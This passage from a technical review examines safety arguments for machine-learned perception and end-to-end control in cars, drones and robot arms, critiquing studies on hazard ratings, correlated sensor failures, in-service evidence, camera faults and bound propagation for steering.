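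One example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. Learned perception determines whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs manual steering. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis of the same function found that severe injuries were possible and that a driver could normally, but not always, prevent them. This finding is enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk.

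The QM rating also depends on how rarely the situation occurs. In the rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, this combination of severity and controllability is QM only if exposure is low or very low. If drivers meet such roads more often, the same malfunction gets a safety rating. The example is partly hypothetical, since the researchers assume that the remaining risk is too high and then require the car to confirm its operating domain with different kinds of sensing. But it shows how an AMLAS argument could fail before the scoping stage, because engineers have nothing to start that stage from if the system analysis allocates no safety requirement to the perception network.

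### Splitting the argument at the model of the world

Jha and colleagues divide the safety argument differently, separating a machine's functions into perception, which builds a model of the world, and action, which uses that model to choose what to do. The argument then needs two claims: that the model is accurate, and that the actions are safe given the model. In STPA terms, this separates the process model from the decision rule.

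They argue that engineers should concentrate on the model. Conventional software can check an action against the model even if a learned component proposed the action, so engineers can assure the action claim by established methods. But this check depends on the model, and a wrong model can make a dangerous action look safe.

The model can be inexact, but Jha and colleagues require it to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action shown to be safe in the model is also safe in the real world. An action that is safe in the real world may still appear unsafe in the model. For example, a model that represents a pedestrian as a metre wider than she is may rule out some safe manoeuvres, but it will not permit a collision with her.

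To keep the model safely approximate, they propose that the software use it to predict each sensor's next reading. If the prediction is nearly right, the software corrects the model slightly. A large error, which they call a surprise, means that a sensor is faulty, the software has misinterpreted its data, or the world has changed unexpectedly, and the software then has to find out which.

In Tempe, for example, Uber's software could have tracked the woman with two models, one for a cyclist and one for a pedestrian. Cyclists usually move along the road and pedestrians often cross it, so the models would have predicted different positions, and the radar and laser measurements would have fitted the pedestrian model better. The software could not make this comparison properly because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

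To argue that this design is safe, engineers have to show that small prediction errors guarantee a safely approximate model, and that the software's response to large errors keeps the model safely approximate. The main threat to the first claim is a consistent blind spot. If the perception system cannot detect red cars, the model will not contain or predict any, and the sensors' reports will seem to confirm its predictions until the machine hits a red car.

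Jha and colleagues would look for such faults by driving a few million simulated miles and comparing the model that perception builds with the simulated world. This takes far fewer miles than measuring rare accidents, because a blind spot for red cars would show up quickly, but only if the simulator includes red cars and draws them realistically.

The proposal is conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. Jha and colleagues think the argument can be made deductive, in the sense Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but they leave the search for defeaters to future work. An obvious defeater is a wrong model that causes no surprise, and they suggest corrupting the sensor data in simulation to test whether the software detects the corruption.

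### When actions determine what the robot sees

The division into a model claim and an action claim works best when the machine's actions hardly affect what it can see. Suppose instead that a robot arm with a camera on its wrist picks up parts from a table where a person is also working. With the arm raised, the camera sees the whole table, and the model correctly includes the person's hand, 60 centimetres from the part. Conventional software confirms that the path down to the part is clear.

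As the arm goes down, the camera gets closer to the table and the hand leaves its view. The model was accurate, and the movement was safe given the model, but the movement has also stopped the robot from updating its model. If the hand can move at 1 metre per second, it could reach the part 0.6 seconds later.

Checking the model's predictions does not help, because small prediction errors are evidence only about what is in view. The model predicts that the camera image will show the part and a small area of table around it, and the image shows exactly that.

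To extend an invariant-set proof to this robot, engineers would have to show that if the model is safely approximate and the action is safe given the model, then after the action the robot is still safe and the model is still safely approximate. Neither of the two original claims ensures that the model will still be safely approximate.

Jha and colleagues' design could fix this because it can add "ghosts" to the model, objects that no sensor has detected but that might be there, such as a car hidden behind a truck. The robot's software could add a ghost hand that spreads at 1 metre per second from where the camera last saw the real one. The checking software would then reject any downward movement that took longer than 0.6 seconds, unless a second camera kept watching the table.

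They also mention a self-driving car that moves into the shade of a truck because the sun is dazzling its cameras, so they clearly recognise that actions affect perception. The split is still useful, but the action claim has to be stronger. Actions must avoid harm given the model and also leave the robot able to maintain a safe model. Engineers also cannot test perception entirely separately, because the action software determines which views the camera gets. For example, a different route might turn the taxiing aircraft towards the sun.

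### Why component figures do not multiply

Calculating a machine's failure rate from the measured failure rates of its components requires knowing whether the components fail independently. Suppose a car detects pedestrians with a camera and a laser scanner, each with its own network, and each misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If the car fails to brake only when both miss, and the misses are independent, multiplying the two rates gives one failure in a million.

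Now suppose there is fog 1 per cent of the time. Each detector misses one pedestrian in 20 in fog and one in 2,000 otherwise, which still averages about one in a thousand. In fog, both detectors miss the same pedestrian one time in 400. Over all conditions, both miss about one pedestrian in 40,000, which is about 25 times the rate given by multiplying their average rates. This happens even though the detectors fail independently within each kind of weather.

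Jha and colleagues also object to combining several networks that interpret the same sensor data, because there is no reason to expect the networks to fail independently. They consider independent failures plausible for different kinds of sensor, but this needs checking too, because fog can affect both a camera and a laser.

An error rate also counts harmless and dangerous errors alike, and which errors are dangerous depends on the other components. In the simple model of the taxiing aircraft, the less common heading error caused all the danger. The error rate also depends on the aircraft's position, which is partly the result of earlier errors. To combine component figures, engineers need either a model of how the components interact, such as the Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft, or cautious bounds that do not assume independence.

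### Evidence that accumulates in service

An operating fleet produces far more data than a test programme, so developers want to use that data to strengthen the safety case. They can run a new network in "shadow mode", where it processes real sensor data but does not control anything. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for turning such data into safety evidence without hiding the difficult conditions in an average.

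The method divides the operating domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each. From *r* successes and *s* failures, it estimates the success rate as (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2) if the engineers had no earlier opinion, and gives the estimate an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). It combines the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs, into an overall estimate for the component. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the failure rates the researchers had set.

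They also tested it with a network that detects people in road pictures:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure from the separate records was also 65.3 per cent, because the researchers took the frequency of each situation from the same pictures, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large. The weighting becomes useful when the frequencies change. If a fifth of the people a vehicle meets are in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the expected rate falls to 57 per cent.

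Herd and colleagues say that because there is so little data on fog, either more testing or a restriction on driving in fog is needed. The data already justify the restriction, because if the 22 cases are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate in fog is about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the average. However, several of the 22 people may have been in the same picture, which would weaken the evidence.

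The method assigns each result to a situation. When the situation is uncertain, it divides the result between the possible ones according to their estimated probabilities. If the software rates one situation 80 per cent likely and another 20 per cent, a failure adds 0.8 failures to the first record and 0.2 to the second. This can badly distort the records of rare situations. If the software gave every clear-day result a 1 per cent chance of belonging to fog at dawn, the 4,242 clear-day results would add about 42 results to the fog record, nearly twice as many as it already contains, and raise the estimated detection rate in fog from 25 to 51 per cent.

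Herd and colleagues tested a similar kind of mislabelling and found that small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. They conclude that mislabelling mainly makes the separate records less informative and does not create false confidence. But by their formula, the uncertainty in this example would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would also seem better supported.

The researchers call the overall figure the component's risk contribution, but it measures detection rather than danger, because it counts a missed person far down the road the same as one just in front of the car. To measure risk, engineers would have to define a failure by what the vehicle needs, for example as not detecting a person by the time the vehicle has to brake. The researchers leave combining several components to future work.

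In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why safety arguments are still more uncertain for AI-based machines than for conventional ones. They identify extensions to conventional safety methods and expect that combining these may reduce the gaps in assurance, though not necessarily close them.

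Conventional practice for software updates does not carry over to learned components. When engineers change a few lines of ordinary code, they can trace which functions the change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so good results from the old version are much weaker evidence about the new one. If a developer retrains the taxiing network after 200,000 runs without an excursion, a cautious engineer would restart the count towards the 300,000 from zero.

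## Robots and vehicles controlled by a single learned network

Most of the methods described so far need a point in the machine where engineers can read a value and compare it with the true value. In the taxiing aircraft, that value is the sideways distance that the network passes to the steering controller. An end-to-end policy has no such point because it is a single learned network that maps sensor data to actions or a planned path, without separately specified stages.

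*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces driving with a single learned network back to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned pictures of the road into steering commands. PilotNet, a later network that learned from human drivers, steered a car on real roads. At a junction, a picture of the road doesn't show whether the car should turn left, turn right or go straight, so newer networks also take a route command as input.

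A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end policy that takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the cup on the shelf". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three usual parts. A visual encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers. A large language model combines these with the instruction and, in some robots, with the joint positions. An action decoder turns the result into movements, often several from a single image. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

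Nobody has specified what the numbers passed between the three parts should mean, even though the parts look like stages. A safety requirement on those numbers would have the same problem as DeepSTPA's entries for individual layers.

### The case for training end to end

Developers have a good reason to give up the separate stages. As *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) summarises it, training the whole system for the driving task avoids the errors that compound when perception, tracking and planning are trained separately. Guan and colleagues add that a perception stage may get better at a detection score that has little to do with planning, and its output can leave out information the planner needs.

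Suppose a pedestrian detector passes to the planner only the objects it rates at least 50 per cent likely to be real. If it rates a dim shape at the roadside at 45 per cent, the planner does not receive the shape and drives as if the road were empty. A single network can learn to slow down a little for a dim shape, because it does not have to decide first whether the shape is a person.

Engineers could fix this fault by passing on the rating along with the object, so the fault does not prove that separate stages are worse. End-to-end training also does not prevent another kind of compounding error. As Guan and colleagues explain, a policy that imitates good drivers is trained on few examples of a car that is already off course, so a small mistake takes the car into an unfamiliar situation, where the policy makes larger mistakes. These errors build up over time as the control loop repeats,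 however few stages the software has.

### What the safety argument loses

With separate perception and control, the loop was *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *g*(*h*(*x*, *e*))), where *h* was perception and *g* the controller. An end-to-end policy π replaces both:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, π(*x*, *e*))

Engineers can still set a requirement on the command. In the earlier example of a vehicle with an 8-metre limit, when the vehicle is 8 metres to the right of the line, any command that moves it 1 to 15 metres to the left is safe. Engineers can derive the safe commands in each state from the vehicle's motion alone, as they could with a perception contract.

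The safety argument for an end-to-end policy cannot combine a proof about the controller with tests of a separate perception network, so it has to rest entirely on tests with images. Errors are also harder to diagnose. Fremont and colleagues could check TaxiNet's steering rule separately by giving it the true position. An end-to-end policy has no position estimate to replace, so the same check cannot show whether a wrong command came from an error in perception or in the choice of action.

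The output is also harder to score than a position estimate, which has one right value, because there are many acceptable ways to pass a parked van. Developers often compare the planned path with the path a human took in a recording. If the human left half a metre of space, a path half a metre further from the van gets the same error as one that scrapes its side. Guan and colleagues warn that such scores often miss collisions and provide little evidence of whether a car can recover from its own mistakes, since the car in a recording follows the same path whatever the network plans.

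### What developers put on the road

The best-documented driverless fleet, Waymo's, does not leave control entirely to a single learned network. Waymo reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving model end to end, with the error signal passing through every part. But the model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and the road layout, and a separate layer in the car checks each path the model generates. Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?* reports that this layer considers physics, traffic rules and the risk of collision.

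How much the layer adds depends on where it gets its information. Waymo's post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that plans the path. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, likewise shows one decoder producing both the driving actions and the predictions about other road users. If the layer relies on these outputs, it may also miss a pedestrian whom the model misses. Waymo's post does not explain what the layer can detect by itself.

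Other developers go further towards a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and describes Tesla's system as end-to-end with cameras only. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a Wayve employee, describes Wayve's AV2.0 as one neural network that performs all driving tasks.

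The chipmaker NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end driving system alongside a conventional safety system. For robotaxis, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a driving model, Alpamayo, with independent safety checks.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. His claim carries some weight because Waymo has tried such systems, but the interview includes no failure rates for them. Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours would suit a company with its head start. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Thirumalai also argues that cameras alone are not enough.

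The contrast between companies may be smaller than their publicity suggests, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that it is greatly exaggerated. The article describes EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data directly to planned paths, objects and road elements. Waymo's researchers found that EMMA had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computation. In any case, Waymo's mileage is evidence about a system that represents objects explicitly and has a path checker, so a developer whose system lacks these features cannot use that mileage to support its own safety argument.

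### Is the control structure a fiction?

*RL-STPA* treats STPA's control structure as unsuitable for a policy trained by trial and reward, because the control logic is spread across the whole network and an analyst cannot isolate the part that produces a given command. On this view, any components an analyst drew inside the network would be invented. The paper therefore uses experiments to search for dangerous scenarios instead of analysing a control structure.

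The opposing view is that a control structure describes responsibilities rather than code. However a drone's software is built, something has to keep the drone away from trees, and the drone still receives feedback and sends commands to its motors. Bowers and Thomas's analysis of the XQ-58A jet supports this view, because the three problems they found were all outside the jet's learned agent.

The second view seems right about everything outside the network. An analyst can list the unsafe commands and examine missing or late feedback without examining the network's internals. The first view is right about the network itself, unless the developers trained an intermediate stage for a stated purpose. Without such a stage, STPA's distinction between a wrong process model and a flawed decision rule does not correspond to any part of the network, and the analyst needs another way to divide up the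 problem.

### Dividing the task into phases

*RL-STPA* divides the mission instead of the network. Its example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop its load within half a metre of the target. *RL-STPA* trains one policy for the whole flight over 20 million time steps, then splits the flight into three phases: flying towards the target, avoiding obstacles, and landing.

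In the obstacle-avoidance tests, the drone started a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side. It made 20 runs in each condition. It succeeded every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 m/s, but its success rate fell to 95 per cent at 4.5 m/s, 55 per cent at 9 m/s and 40 per cent at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90 per cent of runs.

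Even in still air with one tree, where no run failed, the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. The researchers do not count this as a loss, since the drone hit nothing, but they had listed the violation of minimum separation as a hazard at the start. A developer who tracked only completed missions would therefore have missed a hazard that the analysis was meant to prevent.

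They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This is harder to accept, because the policy failed one of its 20 runs at that wind speed. If it has a 95 per cent chance of passing each tree, independently of the others, a drone that has to pass ten trees will complete only about 60 per cent of its flights. In still air the policy completed all 20 runs, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

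Splitting the flight also creates transitions between the phases. In the test, the drone always starts at the same distance from the tree, but in a real flight its speed and angle on arrival depend on the previous phase, and perhaps on a gust. Watson and colleagues calculated where each of their taxiing scenarios was likely to end. The drone analysis does not include this calculation for its phases, so good results for all three would not establish a good result for the whole mission.

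The method led the researchers to add training stages of 3 million steps each, with increasing wind, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results of these changes to later work. They acknowledge that experts have to choose the phases by hand and that the tests show which conditions correlate with failures but not why the failures happen.

### Dividing by instruction or by stage of development

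A car that accepts spoken or written instructions can be told to do something dangerous, such as reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, build a safety case that addresses this risk. Their method, RAISE, has one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. They apply it to SimLingo, a driving model that uses a single camera, drives in a simulator and can comment on what it is doing.

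The safety case for SimLingo starts with an extended version of the usual automotive hazard analysis. The analysis covers nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and identifies what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. It also includes "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. Each situation becomes a separate claim in the safety case, for example that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions at an intersection.

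This gives engineers a claim they can state in words and test. But as Yu and colleagues emphasise, whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene. "Overtake" is fine on an empty road but deadly when a truck is approaching, and if the network does not detect the truck, it has no basis for refusing. The claim about instructions therefore depends on perception, which the safety case covers with a single goal, that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly. That goal still contains most of the difficulty of arguing that the end-to-end policy is safe. The claim also does not cover the many hazards that involve no instruction, such as failing to brake for a child.

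The safe events also deserve more attention. Yu and colleagues regard them as harmless and so give them no risk rating. They justify accepting safe instructions partly because a car that didn't accept them would collect penalty points in the simulator. But a passenger may say "stop" because of something the camera cannot see. A car that ignores that instruction withholds a control action, and this could be the most dangerous mistake on the list.

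Chen and colleagues base the safety case on the work of developing and operating the car, not on the network's internal workings. Their framework follows the Assurance 2.0 approach of Bloomfield and Rushby. It has three phases (requirements, testing and operation), divided into 15 stages, such as planning the tests and handling incidents. For each stage, engineers argue that the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation were adequate, and that someone measured each of these properly. A complete case has at least 150 parts.

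The evidence for Wayve's AV2.0 includes quality scores for the training data, and the test managers' résumés, which are checked against a list of qualifications. Such evidence is available for any network, however opaque, and it covers the developers, whom most STPA studies leave out. It can also include records of what happens in service, where Chen and colleagues suggest using STPA to analyse incidents.

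The framework's weakness is that competent people using sound methods can still produce a car that runs a red light. It replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. For an end-to-end policy, the side claim is the hard part to support, because the network lacks a requirement and dividing the work into 15 stages does not supply one.

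### Do actions depend on the intermediate outputs?

Many systems that developers call end-to-end also produce readable intermediate outputs. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if developers train its parts together for the final driving task, even if it also detects objects or draws a map. Other systems output a written reason for each action. A safety argument can use these outputs as the missing interface only if the action depends on them.

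Suppose a network computes a set of internal values from the camera picture. One branch uses them to list the objects in the scene, and another uses them to plan the path. Because the path is not computed from the list, the two can disagree. The list may correctly include a pedestrian 20 metres ahead while the planned path runs straight through her, or it may be empty even though the car brakes for her. Proving that the list meets a perception contract would therefore show nothing about the path.

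The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned internal values as well as objects, so the path it chooses can reflect things that are not in the list of objects. This helps the model drive but makes the safety argument harder. A separate checker can still use the objects to check the path, as long as they are correct, because it does not need to know why the model chose that path.

The reason a network writes for its action may not be the actual cause. A network that learned from pictures with captions may write "slowing for the cyclist" because people write such things about pictures with cyclists, when it is actually slowing because the car ahead has its brake lights on. A tester could remove the cyclist from the picture and see whether the vehicle still slows, or change the written reason and see whether the action changes too. Either test could mislead, because the edited picture or reason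 may be unlike anything in training, and the network may react to that unfamiliarity instead of the specific change.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a design in which a large learned model would build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties, and could report "unknown" when it could not tell. Other software would plan from that description, and the learned model would not control the machine directly. The paper notes that safety requirements are about objects and distances, not pixels, so the description is the natural place to check them.

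If the planner receives only the description, its action has to depend on that description, and perception contracts apply again. But the planner may not receive any information about the dim shape at the roadside if no one thought to include it in the description. The proposal makes the machine's safety easier to argue, but it gives up part of the benefit that end-to-end training was meant to provide.

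### What robots do when a camera fails

Testers can get more direct evidence by changing a policy's input and observing what the robot does. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, which control a robot arm. One camera shows the whole scene and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. The researchers either blacked out one camera or froze it, so that it kept supplying an old image.

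These are results for π0.5 in simulation when the wrist camera failed at the start of the task:

| | No fault | Black picture | Frozen picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Time steps with unintended contact | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Runs in which the arm moved other objects | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Runs with a sustained force above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |

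Both faults ruin the task, but the frozen picture is much more dangerous. With a black picture, the arm tends to move less. With a frozen one, the commands sent to the arm are almost normal for the first second, because the old picture is still nearly right. After two and a half seconds, they are almost unrelated to the normal ones, as the arm keeps correcting a position that never changes in the picture.

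An analyst could have devised these tests from a diagram showing only the robot, its two cameras and its commands, because missing and outdated feedback are standard causes of unsafe commands in STPA. This is one reason to keep the control structure for such machines.

Suh and colleagues also removed individual objects from one camera's picture while leaving them in the simulated world. Removing objects from the scene camera's picture reduced the success rate from about 95 per cent to between 36 and 57 per cent. Removing them from the wrist camera's picture reduced it to below 3 per cent, although the scene camera still showed every object. In those wrist-camera runs, a list of objects taken from the scene camera could have been correct and still been little help in predicting what the arm would do.

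When the researchers hid most of the robot's arm from the scene camera, π0.5 completed 18.7 per cent of tasks without data on the gripper's position and 63.3 per cent with it. This data did not help the robot find objects that had disappeared from the wrist camera's view.

Removing objects made the pictures unnatural, which may have caused some of the failures. This cannot easily explain the large difference between the cameras, since the pictures from both were unnatural in the same way. A more serious limitation is that the researchers trained only one policy for most conditions, and another training run might produce a policy that relies on the cameras differently.

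Two remedies raised the success rate. Training with a black picture in 20 per cent of the examples raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7 to 53 per cent. The other remedy replaced the faulty camera's data inside the network with an average from normal pictures, which raised success with a black scene camera from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent. But a robot that keeps working without seeing properly has more chances to hit something, and with this second remedy the share of runs in which the arm moved other objects doubled, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent.

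π0.5 controlled a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras and in nine of ten with the scene camera blacked out. In two of those nine successes, the arm touched something it should not have, which the success rate did not reflect, as with the drone that flew too close to the tree.

### Bounding the steering for every strength of fog

Tests like these cover only the faults and conditions that someone tries. Ghalan and colleagues instead calculate how far a disturbance can change the steering over a whole range of conditions. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. The car drove at a constant 20 mph on a highway and on an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

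At each position along the road, they take one clear picture and one with, say, full fog, and blend them:

picture(*s*) = clear + *s* × (fog − clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

They then use bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output from a range of inputs. If a unit computes max(0, 2*s* − 1) and *s* lies between 0 and 1, its output also lies between 0 and 1. Doing this for every layer gives limits on the steering that hold for any strength of fog.

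The computed range can be wider than the true one. The simplest form of the method gives *s* − *s* a range of −1 to 1, because it treats the two terms as independent. Dividing the strengths into 16 pieces narrows this to between −1/16 and 1/16. Ghalan and colleagues use a tighter form of the method but also divide the strengths into 16 pieces, which they found more helpful than a more elaborate algorithm.

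The limit on the steering comes from the lane. The car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. A constant steering error Δδ moves a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* sideways by

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ / (2*L*)

after *T* seconds. With *T* set to 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. The researchers average the steering change along the road and require the average to stay below this tolerance.

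On the highway, the calculation and the driving tests agreed in every case. The network trained only in clear conditions passed in fog and failed at night and in low sun, both on paper and on the road. Part of this agreement is built in, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds from the highway laps on which cars began to leave the lane. They report that the highway verdicts stay the same over a fairly wide range of values, and they used the same value on the arterial road, where the results were more complicated. The table gives the average steering change as a multiple of the tolerance, so anything above 1 fails:

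| Arterial road | At full strength | At the worst single strength | If the strength varies along the road | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | At least 1.01 | Left the lane |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | At least 1.87 | Left the lane |
| Mixed-trained, fog | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.18 | Stayed in lane |
| Mixed-trained, night | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.21 | Stayed in lane |

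For the mixed-trained network, the disagreement between the calculation and the test drives is reasonable, because the calculation allows the fog to change at each of 133 positions in whatever way is worst for the car, and the fog did not change this way in any test drive.

The explanation for the clear-trained network is weaker. Ghalan and colleagues attribute its failures to the intermediate strengths, such as fog at 41 per cent. But the car left its lane in fog at 100 per cent, where the calculated change was within the tolerance, so a problem at an intermediate strength cannot have caused the failure.

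The averaging is a more likely cause. The positions are 1.6 seconds apart. If the steering were wrong by five times the tolerance at three positions in a row, the car would leave its lane long before the third, but the average over 133 positions would rise by only about 0.11. Errors to the left and right also cancel out. The researchers first judged each network by its single worst picture, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds, with more closely spaced pictures, would fit their formula better than an average over a whole lap.

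The calculation measures how much the steering changes from what the same network does in clear conditions, so it does not count errors in clear conditions. A certificate therefore does not mean that the car drives well. The mixed-trained network received a certificate for low sun on the arterial road, where it used the entire 0.668 metres.

The blended pictures are also a rough substitute for weather. A blend halfway between a clear picture and a night picture shows a dim daytime scene with headlights shining on the road, which does not look like dusk. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a mathematical model of fog because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's fog, and blends at intermediate strengths could mislead in a similar way.

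Even so, this is the only one of the four approaches that covers untested conditions, and it needs no interface inside the network. Its main limitation is that the calculation requires more computation as the network grows, so the researchers trained small networks to copy a larger one and certified only the copies. The largest copy has about 102,000 units and controls only the steering, while the robot model OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters. A developer who wants such a bound today has to give up most of the capability that makes a single large network attractive.
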